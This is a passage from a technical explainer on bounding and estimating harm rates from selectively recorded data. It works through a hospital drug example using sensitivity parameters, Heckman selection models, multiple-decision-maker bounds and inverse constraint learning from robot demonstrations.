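For the drug, *q* must then be at least 2%. This raises the lower bound on the harm rate of treating everyone at score 4 from 1.6% to 2.0%, and the upper bound stays at 21.6%.

Assuming that the demonstrators knew what they were doing raises only the lower bound. It gives us reason to expect more harm in the cases they avoided, but doesn't limit how much more. The 2% estimate from importance weighting therefore becomes the lowest possible harm rate. A hospital with a harm limit of 1.8% could reject universal treatment on this assumption, which it couldn't do from the worst-case bounds. Lowering the upper bound would require an argument that the doctors withheld the drug from patients who were *less* likely to be harmed.

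That can happen if many of the 200 didn't need the drug. Doctors can also misjudge which patients to be wary of. At score 9 the assumption has no effect, because there are no treated patients to compare with.

### A limit on the hidden odds

To lower the upper end at score 4, we need to say how much worse the untreated patients could be. The usual way is to limit the ratio of their odds of harm to those of the treated patients. (The odds of an event with probability *p* are $p/(1-p)$.) The sensitivity parameter Γ is the largest ratio allowed in either direction. If the harm rate among treated patients is *p*, then, as Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, writes the restriction,

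$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

Setting Γ to 1 means assuming that the untreated are just like the treated. As Γ grows without limit, the bounds on *q* widen back toward 0 and 1. If *p* is 2% and Γ is 5, *q* lies between 0.4% and 9.3%, and treating everyone at score 4 would harm between 1.7% and 3.5% of them.

This is a large reduction from 21.6%, and it requires assuming only that the untreated patients' odds of harm were no more than five times as high. When harm is rare, even a fivefold increase leaves it fairly rare. The assumption is false if the doctors were good enough at spotting danger. Suppose they recognised an allergy that makes the drug almost certain to cause harm, and withheld the drug from everyone with that allergy. If 50 of the 200 untreated patients had it, *q* would be at least about 25%, and Γ would have to be 16 or more.

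The formula also rules out harm whenever the observed rate is zero. If none of the 800 treated patients had come to harm, *p* would be 0, and so would *q* for any finite Γ. Mansouri warns that these boundary cases need scrutiny when the apparent certainty comes from a fitted model. Small samples can create the same false certainty. A safer calculation starts from the upper confidence limit for *p*, which is about 0.4% by the rule of three for 800 patients without harm. With Γ at 5, *q* could then be as high as 1.8%.

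Γ compares hidden cases with observed cases of the same kind. At score 9 there are no observed cases, so there is no *p*, and the range stays at 0% to 100% whatever the value of Γ. Mansouri had this problem with 2012 records from the lender LendingClub. Of 390,644 loan applications, 180,903 had recorded credit scores below 660, and the company issued no loans in that group. Mansouri therefore fitted a model of default to the issued loans and extended it to all applicants. The results for the group without loans depend first on this extrapolation and then on Γ.

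Guerdan and colleagues use one framework for several kinds of assumption, including limits like Γ and instruments (variables that affect the outcome only by changing whether the action is taken). Each assumption becomes an interval for the same few unknown proportions, so an analyst can change the assumption without changing the rest of the calculation. They say such assumptions are often untestable.

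Analysts can also combine assumptions, and each end of the range then comes from whichever is strictest. These are the harm rates from treating everyone, ignoring sampling error:

| Assumption | Score 4 | Score 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% to 21.6% | 0% to 100% |
| Smoothness, *L* = 2 points per unit | 1.6% to 7.0% | 0% to 9% |
| Harm rises with the score | 1.6% to 3.0% | 3% to 100% |
| Caution tracks danger | 2.0% to 21.6% | 0% to 100% |
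| Γ = 5 | 1.7% to 3.5% | 0% to 100% |
| All four | 2.0% to 3.0% | 3% to 9% |

With all four assumptions in place, Γ has no effect on the last row. But someone who doubts that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's would have to drop both assumptions that use the 3%, and the upper bound at score 4 would then depend on Γ.

### The worst part of the losses

An average can hide a small group who do very badly. Mansouri therefore bounds conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among a chosen share of cases with the largest losses. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, this measure for the worst-off 5% of patients is the overall harm rate divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. With Γ at 5, its bounds at score 4 are 34% and 69%. That range is 35 percentage points wide, compared with less than two for the overall harm rate, because all the possible extra harm falls within the worst-off group.

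Mansouri's main application is to the errors of predictive models, where the visible errors may reveal little about the hidden ones. Suppose one model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. The record contains the true outcome for a quarter of all cases, half of them 0 and half 1, so both models are wrong in half of the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first model is wrong in 25% of its worst half of all cases, and the second is wrong in all of its worst half. If every hidden outcome is 1, these figures are reversed. Limiting the hidden outcomes by setting Γ to 5 still doesn't show which model is worse, since each could be wrong in anywhere from 50% to 100% of its worst half.

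Mansouri calculates such ranges using the fact that a yes-or-no outcome gives each hidden case only two possible losses. The upper end comes from giving the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, and the lower end from giving it the lowest. The same choice is the worst one wherever the cutoff for "large" losses falls, so the method doesn't need a separate search at each cutoff. Every value in the interval is compatible with the record and with Γ. The method requires losses with a known maximum and some chance of observing the outcome in every kind of case.

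Mansouri also took loans whose repayment outcomes were known, selectively hid some of those outcomes using a true Γ of 3, and compared three models of default in pairs. With Γ assumed to be 1, the method gave a verdict in all 120 comparisons, but 16 were wrong. With the correct Γ, no verdict was wrong, but the method reached one in only 37 of 60 comparisons for the worst 5% of losses and in none for the worst 10%. In practice the correct Γ would be unknown, and when Mansouri assumed a value below 2, the intervals, before any widening for sampling error, never contained the true risk.

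### Extrapolating from near misses

Losses without a known maximum need a different approach. Extreme-value theory offers one by using how close the observed cases came to disaster. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which measurements exceed a high threshold follow approximately one family of curves, whatever the distribution as a whole looks like. If *y* is the distance beyond the threshold, the chance of going at least that far, once past it, is

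$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ describes how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger excesses become rarer. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and when ξ is negative, the excesses have a maximum. Analysts fit both numbers to the near misses and use the formula to estimate the probability of an accident, even if the data contain no accidents. *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) does this for collisions at road junctions, using the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

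Even when its assumptions hold, the extrapolation is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 10,000 pairs of cars pass through a junction, 100 of them miss each other by less than a second, and the fitted scale is 0.2 seconds. A collision lies one second beyond the threshold. If ξ is 0, its probability is about 0.7 in 10,000. But with only 100 near misses, the 95% interval for ξ is roughly −0.2 to 0.2. Holding the scale fixed, the probability of a collision ranges from zero at the lower end of that interval to about 3 in 10,000 at the upper end.

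Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recently applied this approach to AI models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each of many test queries would produce a particular harmful response, then extrapolated from the largest of these probabilities to predict what would happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. A query with a small but measurable chance of a harmful response is a kind of near miss, and it gives much more information than a count of zero. However, the forecast only covers more queries of the same kind. If the testers avoided certain subjects, queries on those subjects could have a different tail.

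Avoidance causes the same difficulty elsewhere. Drivers brake when a gap gets small, so the recorded gaps describe traffic in which people brake, and the fitted curve doesn't give the collision rate for a machine that fails to brake. In the drug example, a blood test could show how close each treated patient came to kidney failure. This might improve the estimate of 2% among treated patients at score 4, but untreated patients never took the drug, so they have no near misses to measure. Applying the treated patients' tail to them has the same effect as setting Γ to 1. The method seems well suited to the problem of too few accidents, but it needs one of the other assumptions to cover cases that people avoided.

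### What data can refute

Data can show that *L* is too small. If the harm rate changes faster than *L* between two supported cases, the assumption is false. Khan and colleagues saw this in an experiment with a standard dataset on yeast proteins, where they removed a policy's less likely actions and tried to recover its value. With *L* at 2, the fitted model satisfied the limit in every sample of up to 4,000 cases, but in only 11% of samples of 10,000. With *L* at 3 it always did. A false value can thus look fine until the sample is large. (Part of the change may come from the model, since the standard penalty that keeps its slopes gentle matters less as data accumulate.)

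The steepest observed slope is only a minimum for *L*, because harm may change faster where there are no observations. Koo and colleagues therefore say that whether a given *L* is large enough generally can't be verified. If there is hidden selection, even that minimum may be wrong. The 2% harm rate among treated patients at score 4 and the 3% rate in the trial suggest a slope of half a percentage point per unit. But if *q* is 7%, the rate from treating everyone is 3% at both scores, so the record is compatible with an *L* of zero.

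The hospital's record sets no minimum for Γ, because it is consistent with every value of *q*. A trial at score 4 could provide one. If the trial found a harm rate of 6%, *q* would have to be 22%, and the untreated patients' odds of harm would be about 14 times those of the treated, which would rule out a Γ of 5. A rate of 2.5% would be compatible with a Γ of 5 at score 4 but would not test it at any other score. An audit can serve the same purpose for past loans or tests whose outcomes exist but are missing from the record, and Mansouri gives a rule for choosing which to recover. However, an audit cannot recover the outcome of a treatment that never took place.

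Because the data don't determine the constants, analysts can start from the decision. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, raise *L* until the conclusion fails and compare that value with slopes in the supported region. Khan and colleagues likewise advise against committing to one value in advance. A hospital that would accept a harm rate of up to 10% at score 9 can treat everyone with that score as long as *L* is no more than 2.3 percentage points per unit. If its limit is 5% at score 4, it can treat everyone with that score as long as Γ is no more than about 10.

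Comparing *L* with observed slopes requires choosing which slope to use. The steepest may be noise, so Ma and colleagues use a high percentile. In their simulated example, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile raised *L* from about 5 to about 14. For the drug, an *L* of 2.3 is more than four times the slope between scores 4 and 6, which is somewhat reassuring if hidden selection is mild and there is no threshold above score 6. A trial at score 8 would help address the possibility of a threshold. If it found a harm rate of 5%, the cap at score 9 would fall from 9% to 7%, and two percentage points of that cap would still depend on *L*.

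## Selection models: correcting for why actions were avoided

An analyst who sets Γ to 5 assumes a limit on how much more vulnerable the untreated patients could be. With a selection model, the analyst tries to estimate the difference instead. The model describes the doctors' choices and the drug's effects together, and the analyst uses the connection between them to estimate what the drug would have done to patients who never took it. If the model's assumptions hold, this gives one harm rate rather than a range, even when the doctors acted on signs they didn't record.

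### Reweighting with exact probabilities

Importance weighting also starts from the doctors' choices, so its failure under hidden selection might look like a problem of badly estimated probabilities. At score 4, though, we know the treatment probability exactly, and the estimate is still 2%. The weights can make the treated group match all patients in its recorded features. But among people with the same recorded features *x*, those who got the drug may still differ from the rest. If *y* is a person's outcome on the drug and *E* stands for an average, then

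$$E[y \mid x,\ \text{treated}] \;\neq\; E[y \mid x],$$

and weights based on *x* can only recover the left-hand side.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients were visibly frail. The doctors treated 40 of them, and 8 were harmed. They also treated 760 of the other 800, and 8 of those were harmed. These figures match the record's totals of 800 treated and 16 harmed. An analyst who knew which patients were frail would count each treated frail patient five times, and would estimate that treating everyone would harm 4.8% of patients. An analyst who didn't know would estimate 2%, even if the hospital reported its exact treatment rate.

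*Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the early Covid-19 pandemic. Only people with symptoms or at high risk got tests, so many studies included people partly because of how the disease had affected them. Reweighting by recorded features could not reliably correct this.

### Heckman's two equations

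The economist James Heckman developed the standard selection model in the 1970s for problems such as estimating women's wages, which researchers could see only for women with jobs. It has one equation for the decision and another for the outcome:

$$\text{treat if } \; w\gamma + v > 0, \qquad\qquad y = x\beta + \varepsilon.$$

In the first equation, *w* is the list of recorded features that influence the decision, γ is the list of weights on them, and *v* is everything unrecorded that inclines the doctor to treat. In the second, *y* is the outcome on the drug, here a patient's loss of kidney function. The recorded features that influence that loss are listed in *x*, β gives their effects, and ε covers the unrecorded influences. The record contains *w* and *x* for every patient, but *y* only for treated patients.

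Heckman assumed that *v* and ε follow a joint normal distribution, with standard deviations 1 and σ. The correlation between them, ρ, measures hidden selection. If doctors withhold the drug from patients who look frail, a high *v* tends to go with a low ε, so ρ is negative. If ρ is 0, the doctors used no relevant information beyond the record, and reweighting works.

A treated patient must have a *v* above −*w*γ. The average of a standard normal variable above −*a* is

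$$\lambda(a)=\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the cumulative probability, which here equals the probability of treatment. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. Each unit of *v* goes with an average change of ρσ in ε, so the average outcome among treated patients is

$$E[y \mid x, w,\ \text{treated}] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(w\gamma).$$

The last term is the bias from hidden selection. λ is 0.11 for patients whom doctors treat 95% of the time, 0.57 at 65%, and 2.06 at 5%, so the bias is largest for the patients doctors treat least often.

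Mai and Wu (2023) describe the usual two-step procedure in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*. The analyst first fits a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no choices based on the normal curve, to the decisions about all patients. The fit estimates γ, which gives a value of λ for each treated patient. The analyst then regresses the treated patients' outcomes on *x* and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and *x*β without the λ term predicts the average outcome if everyone took the drug.

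Suppose the patients at score 4 were randomly assigned in equal numbers to a bolder doctor, who treats 95% of her patients, and a cautious doctor, who treats 65% of his. The bolder doctor's treated patients lose 10.0 points of kidney function on average, and the cautious doctor's lose 8.6. The cautious doctor's treated patients have a λ that is 0.46 higher and a loss that is 1.4 points smaller, so ρσ is about −3. Setting λ to zero gives an average loss of 10.3 points if everyone at score 4 took the drug, compared with 9.4 among the patients who did.

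### What happens without an instrument

The calculation was possible because the doctor's identity changed λ and nothing else. That makes the doctor's identity an instrument, which belongs in *w* but not in *x*.

Without one, the same features determine both *x*β and λ, and the second regression can separate their effects only by the shape of λ. Mai and Wu point out that λ is roughly a straight line over a wide range, which makes the estimates unstable. For instance, as *w*γ rises from −3 to 0 in steps of 1, λ falls by 0.91, 0.85 and 0.73. If doctors treat fewer patients as kidneys get worse, a nearly straight rise in λ is very hard to distinguish from harm that rises steadily with the kidney score. Any real curve in the effect of the score can also be mistaken for hidden selection.

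A selection model's coefficients can sometimes be identified without an instrument, but the estimates are less credible because they rely on assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or the equations. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) proves that this is possible for count outcomes if the errors are jointly normal and some further conditions hold. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) doesn't require normal errors or a linear selection equation, but still assumes that the outcome equation is linear.

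In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) used artificial data with a known answer to measure how much an instrument matters. Each run had 2,000 points with a single feature spread evenly from −3 to 3, and the outcome followed a wavy curve plus normal noise. The chance that a point's outcome entered the training data, its selection probability, fell from about 95% to about 5% as the feature rose. Selection also depended on an instrument and on unrecorded noise. The correlation between this noise and the noise in the outcome, ρ, ranged from 0 to 0.9. Howe checked how often 90% intervals contained new outcomes in the avoided region, where the selection probability was 30% or less, and averaged over eight runs.

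At a ρ of 0.9, the intervals of a deep ensemble contained the outcome only 64.4% of the time. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks with different random starting points, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Here the networks all learned the same biased curve, so their predictions were wrong but similar. Reweighting with the exact selection probabilities lowered coverage to 43.1%, because points in the avoided region mostly entered the data when their noise was unusual, and reweighting gives those points the most influence. The two-step correction with an instrument had 88.9% coverage and almost no bias. The uncorrected methods did fine when ρ was 0, so a shortage of data in the avoided region does not explain their failure.

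When Howe ran the experiment without the instrument, the two-step correction covered 40.3% and the deep ensemble covered 28.8%. A version of the correction that fits both equations at once covered 84.7%, because its networks' predictions differed so much that the wide intervals usually contained the outcome. Its predictions in the avoided region were still off by 0.58 on average, more than the standard deviation of the noise, and it estimated ρ at 0.14 instead of 0.9.

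These data came from Heckman's equations except for the curve, so the 88.9% measures how well the correction works when its assumption about the errors is true. Howe's tests on real house prices and wine ratings were harder, though Howe still chose which values to hide and built in an instrument. Among methods that lacked the hidden values, the two-step method had the smallest calibration error (the gap between stated and actual coverage) in the avoided region, but no method reached 90% coverage.

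Howe also fitted the model to published test scores of machine-learning systems, where researchers choose which results to report. These data had no instrument, and the estimate of ρ reached 1 or −1 in 8 of 13 fits.

### Two doctors with different levels of caution

Instruments often come from chance differences in who made a decision. Howe suggests using the site, sensor or annotator that produced the data, or deliberate randomness in how a system collected it. Economists use differences in caution between judges, doctors or examiners, an approach that *Leniency Designs* (2025) calls a leniency or judge design. It requires that cases are assigned at random and that the assignment affects outcomes only through the decision.

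Suppose the hospital's record at score 4 also names the doctor. Each of the two doctors saw 500 randomly assigned patients:

| | Treated | Harmed | Not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 325 | 3 | 175 |
| Bolder doctor | 475 | 13 | 25 |

The totals are again 800 treated and 16 harmed. Because patients were assigned to the doctors at random, the harm rate from treating everyone should be the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. Worst-case bounds put that rate between 0.6% and 35.6% using the cautious doctor's patients, and between 2.6% and 7.6% using the bolder doctor's. The rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 2.6% and 7.6%.

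Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that this procedure gives the tightest possible bounds for any number of decision-makers. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, they are

$$\max_j\, h_j \;\le\; \text{harm rate} \;\le\; \min_j\,(h_j+n_j),$$

where $h_j$ is the share of decision-maker *j*'s cases that received the action and came to harm, and $n_j$ is the share that did not receive it.

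Knowing the doctors' names reduces the range from 20 percentage points to five. If the rate is at least 2.6%, at least 10 of the 200 untreated patients would have come to harm, so *q* is at least 5%. This rules out the 2% estimate from importance weighting, which nobody could refute from the combined record. It also means Γ is at least 2.6. These figures ignore sampling error, which is considerable with so few harmed patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.6% lower bound alone runs from about 1.5% to 4.4%.

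Both ends of the range come from the bolder doctor's record. The cautious doctor's record helps to show who was left out. If the bolder doctor would treat everyone the cautious doctor would, an assumption economists call monotonicity, then the bolder doctor's 150 extra treatments account for the 10 extra harms, a rate of 6.7%. That is about seven times the 0.9% rate among patients both doctors would treat. The cautious doctor was apparently good at spotting danger, although the 95% interval for the 6.7% is about 1% to 12%. Monotonicity fails if the cautious doctor treats some patients the bolder doctor would refuse, perhaps because the two doctors worry about different symptoms. The bounds of 2.6% and 7.6% do not require monotonicity.

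The record has no outcomes under treatment for the 25 patients whom even the bolder doctor refused to treat. If they were at least as vulnerable as the 150 patients, the lower bound would rise to 2.9%, but the upper bound would not change.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a third doctor treated everybody, we could read off the answer directly. In Heckman's model, λ approaches zero as the probability of treatment approaches one, and so does the bias. Econometricians call the use of such cases identification at infinity, because *w*γ must grow without limit for the probability to reach one. *On semiparametric estimation of the intercept of the sample selection model* (2023) notes that one early estimator of this kind has the drawback of averaging over a smaller and smaller fraction of the data. The instrument must also vary enough to move the probability of selection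 from 0 to 1, a necessary condition that *Relaxing monotonicity in endogenous selection models and application to surveys* (2020) calls "large support".

Careful demonstrators make that condition hard to meet. The patients they are almost certain to treat are mostly healthy, and without a further assumption, we can't infer from those patients' outcomes how the drug would affect other patients.

When nobody is fully lenient, an analyst can extrapolate from the most lenient decision-makers. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) did this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, using 595,186 cases and 268 judges in New York City. To test whether judges treated equally risky white and Black defendants differently, they needed the average risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime) among all defendants, including those in jail. They plotted each judge's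 misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the fitted line or curve to a release rate of 100%. More lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates, as expected if judges release the safest defendants first.

Arnold and colleagues tried three shapes, and also calculated bounds that required no extrapolation:

| Estimated average risk | White defendants | Black defendants |
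|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Bounds from overall rates | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% |

The three shapes fit similarly over much of the range of release rates, but their estimates of the difference between the two groups range from 6.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The main finding, that judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants, held under all three. If average risk for white defendants is set at the local linear estimate, average risk for Black defendants would have to be 51.6%, close to its upper bound, for the disparity to disappear.

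To check the extrapolation, Arnold and colleagues repeated it with predicted misconduct in place of actual misconduct. They could calculate predictions for jailed defendants too, so they knew the true averages. The extrapolations came close, although the 95% interval of the local linear fit narrowly missed the average for white defendants. This is reassuring about risks that the recorded features predict, but the method is meant to deal with risks they don't predict, which could follow a different curve.

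Hidden selection does not always make a large difference. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used the same method to evaluate a program that recommends which defendants to release. After correction, the gap in recommended release rates between equally risky white and Black defendants was 7.9 percentage points. An estimate based only on released defendants would have been 1.2 points lower.

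### One record, three harm rates

Extrapolation is riskier for the drug, where harm is rare and the choice of curve can more than double the estimate. A straight line through the two doctors' harm rates among treated patients, 0.9% and 2.7%, gives an estimate of 3.0% if every patient were treated. This assumes that the untreated patients' harm rate would exceed the treated patients' rate by the same amount for both doctors. Gkatzionis and colleagues discuss a method by Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth that relies on this kind of assumption. The instrument can change who is selected, but not the size of the difference between seen and unseen cases.

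A version of Heckman's model for yes-or-no outcomes replaces the straight-line assumption with an assumption of normal errors. It assumes that harm occurs when an underlying normal variable crosses a threshold, and that the two doctors differ only in how readily they treat. Fitting it to the two doctors' data gives a ρ of about −0.57 and a harm rate of 3.8% if everyone took the drug.

Chen and colleagues study a condition under which data from several decision-makers give the exact rate. Unrecorded features may change how differently the decision-makers treat a case, but these changes must be uncorrelated with the risk of harm. The rate for everyone is then

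$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{treated and harmed},\,Z)}{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{treated},\,Z)},$$

where *Z* is the decision-maker's identity and Cov is the covariance, calculated among cases with the same recorded features. With two doctors, this is the difference in total harm divided by the difference in treatment rates, or 2 percentage points divided by 30. The result is 6.7%, the same number as before. Under monotonicity it describes only the 150 extra patients, but under this condition it describes everybody.

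Chen and colleagues give three situations in which the condition holds. In the first, the record contains everything that predicts the outcome. In the second, the unrecorded features that affect the decision are independent of those that affect the outcome. Neither situation allows hidden selection, and in both the two doctors would have equal harm rates among treated patients. The third allows hidden selection but requires the bolder doctor to be 30 percentage points more likely to treat every kind of patient. This is hard to believe, since both doctors would presumably treat the sturdiest patients almost every time. Chen and colleagues also say that the condition may often be implausible.

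| Further assumption | Harm rate if everyone took the drug | Harm rate among the 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% to 7.6% | 0% to 100% |
| The 25 at least as vulnerable as the 150 | 2.9% to 7.6% | 6.7% to 100% |
| Straight line | 3.0% | 9% |
| Normal errors | 3.8% | 23% |
| The condition of Chen and colleagues | 6.7% | 81% |

The three single estimates all fit the record of both doctors exactly, and differ only in what they imply about the 25 patients whom the bolder doctor refused. Evidence from outside the record, such as the trial, can help choose between them. The trial gave a ceiling of 3% at score 4, on the assumption that harm rises with the score. Sampling error aside, that ceiling would rule out the estimates of 3.8% and 6.7% and leave the straight-line estimate about right.

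Without such evidence, the bounds may also be more useful than a doubtful single estimate. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers, and hid the outcomes of applicants the officers rejected. They then trained classifiers to predict repayment. Reweighting by recorded features did about as well as ignoring the selection. Classifiers trained to do well in the worst case within the bounds did better than those trained on the single estimate, even when the data met the condition that estimate requires. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ratio of covariances is hard to estimate well.

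### Checking the premises

If patients were assigned to the two doctors at random, the two groups should be similar in every recorded feature, which analysts can check. In the New York data, a test of this kind found no clear imbalance, with p-values of 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants. A test like this cannot detect unrecorded differences, such as those that arise when nervous or frail patients ask to see the cautious doctor.

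The premise that the decision-maker has no other effect on the outcome is harder to check. Arnold and colleagues call it fundamentally untestable, though they think it reasonable for bail judges, who make only one decision about each defendant. Doctors make many decisions about each patient. If the bolder doctor also orders frequent blood tests, the drug will do less harm to that doctor's patients than it would to the cautious doctor's. Chen and colleagues say that the premise holds automatically with selective labels, since a case's recorded outcome depends only on its true outcome and on whether the decision reveals it. For the drug, that assumes a patient's true outcome would be the same with either doctor.

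Sometimes the data contradict the premises. If 40 of the cautious doctor's 325 treated patients had been harmed, the lower bound from that doctor would be 8%, above the bolder doctor's upper bound of 7.6%. That would mean the assignment was not random, the doctors affected the outcome in some other way, or the sample was misleading. Under monotonicity, the bolder doctor should also have at least as many harmed patients as the cautious one, which provides a second check. Passing these checks does not show that the premises are true, because large violations can still leave the bounds overlapping.

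Testing the assumed shape requires data from a third doctor. If that doctor treated 80% of patients, the harm rate among those patients would be about 1.5% with normal errors, 1.8% with the straight line, and 2.0% if being bolder raised a doctor's chance of treating every kind of patient by the same amount. Telling these rates apart would take many thousands of patients. The test would also cover only the range between the most cautious doctor and the boldest, and the curve could bend beyond it.

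That matters because the boldest demonstrator may have had a good reason to stop. If all 25 patients had a severe allergy to the drug, the harm rate from treating everyone would be close to 7.6%, and we couldn't tell this from either the straight line or the normal curve. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a cautious approach to the same problem in bail. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, researchers simulate several release practices, each based on a different assumption about the role of unrecorded information.

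At score 9, every doctor refused every patient, so differences in caution between doctors don't help estimate the drug's harm. A selection model with a linear outcome equation still produces an estimate by extending a line from the scores where some patients were treated. If the line passes through the trial's 3% at score 6 and the uncorrected 2% at score 4, it reaches 4.5% at score 9. Replacing the 2% with the straight-line correction of 3.0% gives about 3% at score 9. The correction that assumes normal errors gives 1.8%, and the 6.7% estimate gives −2.5%, which is impossible. These differences come from the corrections at score 4 and the assumption that harm follows a line, since the record has no treatment outcomes at score 9.

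## Inferring danger from what demonstrators avoided

No doctor has ever given the drug to a patient with score 9. Most of the methods so far treat this as missing data, but it is also evidence of what the doctors believed, since people who turn down something useful usually have a reason. Roboticists have taken this idea furthest in inverse constraint learning, where they try to infer the limits a demonstrator was following from what the demonstrator could have done but didn't.

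### A detour on a small grid

Suppose someone steers a robot across a floor of twelve cells. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and each move has a penalty of 1.

| T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X | Y | Goal |
| B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |

The straight route from Start to Goal, through X and Y, takes three moves. The operator sends the robot along the top row instead, which takes five. We can treat this detour as a sign of danger if four premises hold:

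1. The operator wanted to reach Goal in as few moves as possible.
2. The operator knew about the straight route and its length.
3. The operator picked the shortest route that satisfied some safety limit.
4. Nothing else ruled out the straight route, such as a locked door.

The operator must then have judged the straight route unsafe. To conclude that it really is unsafe, we also have to assume that the operator was right.

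If so, at least one of X and Y is unsafe. The six cells the robot visited are safe. The detour gives no evidence about the bottom row, because that route also takes five moves and the operator had no reason to prefer it. Of the 64 possible combinations of safe and unsafe among the six unvisited cells, 48 remain.

A second errand can show whether X itself is unsafe. Suppose the robot has to get from T2 to B2 and takes four moves, going through T1, Start and B1. The only shorter route passes through X, and the other cells on that route are safe, so X is unsafe. That is also enough to explain the first detour, so Y could be safe or unsafe.

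### From detours to a map of unsafe cells

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this argument into an algorithm. It needs safe demonstrations, the quantity that each demonstrator was trying to minimise, and a description of how the robot can move. For each demonstration, it generates trajectories with the same start and end but lower values of that quantity. Each trajectory is a list of positions and controls, so it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The algorithm starts at one of these lower-value trajectories, moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving the set of such trajectories, and repeats, a method called hit-and-run sampling. Each sampled trajectory must break the unknown limit somewhere, or the demonstrator would have preferred it.

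A long unsafe trajectory gives little information, because only one of its many cells has to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore also alter short stretches of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If an unsafe trajectory differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point must be unsafe.

The algorithm then looks for a map that fits all the trajectories. Let $o_i$ be 1 if cell *i* is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The map has to satisfy

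$$\sum_{i\in D} o_i = 0 \;\text{ for every demonstration } D, \qquad \sum_{i\in C} o_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every cheaper trajectory } C.$$

On the small grid, the first detour gives $o_X+o_Y\ge 1$ and the second gives $o_X\ge 1$. Finding whole numbers that meet such conditions is an integer programming problem. Many maps may meet them, so the algorithm can test each cell by assuming it is safe and looking for a map that still meets all the conditions. If no such map exists, the cell must be unsafe, given the premises.

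In an example with 25 cells and a U-shaped unsafe region, there are more than 33 million possible maps of which cells are safe. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if we use only the fact that the visited cells are safe. If we also infer that every shorter route the demonstrators avoided crosses an unsafe cell, only 3 maps remain. These maps differ in just two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. More demonstrations would not help, because no task has a shorter route that crosses only one of the two.

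### The learnable edge of an unsafe region

To prove that a cell is unsafe, we need a trajectory that is better than the demonstrated one by the demonstrator's objective and whose other cells are all known to be safe. The unsafe cell must therefore be one step away from a safe one. Chou and colleagues prove more generally that every state that safe demonstrations can show to be unsafe lies within one step's length of the unsafe region's edge, and that for continuous motion only the edge itself can be learned. In a three-by-three block of unsafe cells, we can't determine whether the centre is unsafe, however many demonstrations we collect.

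A robot that moves like the demonstrator's and avoids the edge will never reach the centre. But a robot with a longer stride might step over the edge and land in the centre, which could be the most dangerous part.

Parts of the unsafe region's boundary can also be impossible to learn from demonstrations. If a robot minimizing distance drove straight along a wall, there was no shorter route for it to avoid, so its path is no evidence that the wall is dangerous.

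Assuming a form for the safety limit can make up for missing demonstrations. In one of the experiments, a robot crossed hilly ground on which it would slip wherever the slope reached 0.05. The algorithm assumed that safety depended only on slope, and it recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration. This assumption serves the same purpose as the ones that linked score 9 to score 6. The slope assumption would fail if some of the flat ground were icy.

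### Learning limits with a simulated rule-breaker

A grid becomes impractical when a robot's state has dozens of dimensions. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network that estimates whether each action in each state is permitted. They illustrate the idea with two bridges, one of which has a lion on it. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there to arrive quickly takes the lion's bridge. An expert who knows about the lion goes the long way round. The agent could learn from that detour to avoid the bridge without knowing about the lion.

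Their model lets the demonstrator make mistakes. The probability of a permitted trajectory τ with reward $r(\tau)$ is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\text{permitted }\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')}},$$

where a larger β means a more reliable demonstrator. Forbidding a well-paid trajectory that the expert never took removes a large term from the denominator, so the expert's actual choices become more probable. Suppose the straight route and the detour were the only routes from Start to Goal, each move cost one unit of reward, and β were 1. With both routes permitted, the operator would take the detour 12% of the time. With the straight route forbidden, the operator would always take it. One detour therefore favours a ban by about 8 to 1, and two independent detours by about 70 to 1.

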